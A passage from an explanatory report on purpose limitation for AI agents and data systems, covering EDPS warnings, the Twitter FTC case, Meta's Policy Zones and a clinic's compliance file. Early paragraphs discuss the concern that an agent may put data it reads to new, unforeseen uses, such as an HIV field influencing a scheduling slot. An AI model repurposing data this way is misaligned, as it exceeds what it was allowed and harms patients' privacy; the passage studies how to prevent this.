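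The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, published its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* in November 2025. The report looks ahead to emerging technologies and is much less specific than the Spanish guidance. It warns that organisations may struggle to determine in advance which data an agent will gather and for what purposes, and that an agent might decide on new uses for data as it pursues its goals.

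Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that such warnings misplace the problem because the EDPS describes the agent as if it were an employee who could reconsider the job. In their view, an agent can act only through the tools and data its developer provides. If it reads too much, the developer failed to restrict its access, and regulators should examine its permissions instead of its supposed reasoning.

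This is a good argument about responsibility, but the regulators largely agree with it. One of the ICO's main findings is that an agent's design, including its data and tools, affects how the law applies. Osmond and Jego base their account of the ICO's position on a law firm's summary and an ICO blog post. The AEPD's recommendations include limits on data access, lists of approved tools and checks on the arguments of each tool call.

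Permissions also leave a gap that the EDPS's warning covers. An assistant allowed to read the HIV field for treatment can still use it to choose a slot. Osmond and Jego themselves criticise the EU's AI Act, arguing that a developer cannot foresee an agent's intermediate steps. An unforeseen step can put the data to a new use even when the agent uses only permitted tools, so the clinic needs to control where the information flows after the agent has read it.

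### Twitter's security phone numbers

In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle a case brought by the US Department of Justice on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). From 2013 to 2019, Twitter had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, for example by sending login codes. More than 140 million users supplied them. Twitter also let advertisers use this information to target ads by matching it against their own contact lists. The government alleged that Twitter had deceived its users and violated a 2011 FTC order.

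Checking for noninterference would have caught this. If two accounts differ only in the phone number supplied for security, and only one of those numbers is on an advertiser's list, only that account becomes eligible for the advertiser's campaign. The prohibited information therefore changes a visible action. Any attempt to prove noninterference would have failed at the step where phone numbers are matched to the list. A harness-style purpose label that allowed only security would have blocked the match when the advertising system tried to use the number.

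The label has to record why Twitter collected each phone number. A user might supply one number for login codes and agree to advertising based on another, and an access rule that let the advertising system read "phone numbers" would let it read both. The relation ≡ therefore has to treat accounts as equivalent if they differ only in a security number, but not if they differ in a number the user supplied for advertising.

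Outsiders can test for this kind of use too. In a 2019 study of Facebook, Giridhari Venkatadri and colleagues added a phone number to an account only for login security, and found that advertisers could then use the number to target the account.

However, the FTC's case was about deception, and the formal property doesn't cover what a company tells its users. If Twitter had clearly said it would also use the numbers for advertising, it would still have failed the test, but the claim that it had hidden this use would have been much weaker.

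### Policy Zones at Meta

*How Meta Enforces Purpose Limitation via Privacy Aware Infrastructure at Scale*, published in August 2024, describes Policy Zones, a system that applies information-flow control to Meta's own services to enforce purpose limits across the company. Meta had previously relied on access lists and on checks that engineers wrote into the code wherever it read restricted data. Those checks didn't control how the data was used after it was read, so engineers had to keep data for different purposes physically separate or trace its movements by other means.

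With Policy Zones, engineers annotate a data asset, such as a database table or column, to show which restriction applies. When code handling a request reads that data, the rest of the request runs in a "zone" that carries the restriction. The system then checks whether the code writes to any database or log, or calls any service, that lacks a matching annotation. For large batch jobs, the system compares the annotations on the tables a query reads with those on the tables the query writes to.

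Engineers first run the system in a mode that only records violations. They then deal with each one in one of three ways:

- If the rule allows the flow, they annotate the destination, so that the restriction follows the data there.
- If the rule forbids the flow, they block it.
- If the result no longer carries the restricted information, they reclassify it, which is a controlled release.

Once they have dealt with the violations, they turn on enforcement, and the system blocks new ones.

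Policy Zones covers Meta's web servers, back-end services and data warehouse, where the company has millions of data assets. At this scale, even the overhead of checking labels was a problem, and Meta had to simplify how it represented them. No proof described so far, including the one for seL4, covers a system of this size.

Run-time enforcement gives a weaker assurance than a theorem, and it still depends on people to translate a legal requirement into a rule, find the data the rule covers, and judge whether each flagged flow is allowed. In a case like Twitter's, annotating the phone number column would work only if someone had kept the numbers collected for security separate from the others, and an engineer who wrongly approved the flow to advertising would have made the violation permanent.

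### What to put in a compliance file

A compliance file should state the proved result narrowly enough that an engineer could refute it. For the clinic, it might read as follows:

> In version 3.1 of the scheduling component, changes to the HIV field, the listed HIV medicines or the listed letters can change the slot offered only if they change the value *r*. This assumes the labels, visible actions and outside services set out in the appendix.

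The file can also include the claim that no scheduling run reads the HIV field, if the clinic has shown that separately. The proof should come with the checker's output and the exact version of the software, so that a regulator's expert can repeat the check.

The legal part of the file needs its own evidence, including the notice the clinic gave patients, its legal basis for processing, and the Article 9 condition it relies on for health data. If the clinic treats the blood-sample exception as a further use, a named person should record the Article 6(4) assessment and explain why *r* reveals no more than necessary. For HIPAA, the clinic should document which information each component needs and why.

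Webber, in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, recommends deciding before deployment whether an agent needs each field of data. For example, an agent that chooses suppliers may need only a risk score, not the full files of every lawsuit against them. The clinic could record this judgment for each field the scheduler receives and support it with the comparison of rewards.

The file must also cover what happens after deployment. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns that an organisation that can't reconstruct where data went will struggle to justify its compliance with purpose limitation or minimisation. Navaie's *From Rights to Runtime* proposes a gate that checks the purpose of data before the data leaves the system. The gate's log would show whether the labels in the proof were the ones in use. The clinic should also include the results of paired tests on the live version, proof that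 it deleted data on time, and a record of every change that required a new check.

The clinic should not shorten its result to "our assistant does not use HIV status". The assistant uses HIV status for treatment instructions, and reading the field counts as processing under the GDPR even if it has no effect. A US clinic that published the shorter claim could also face a complaint that it had deceived its patients, even though the proof was correct.
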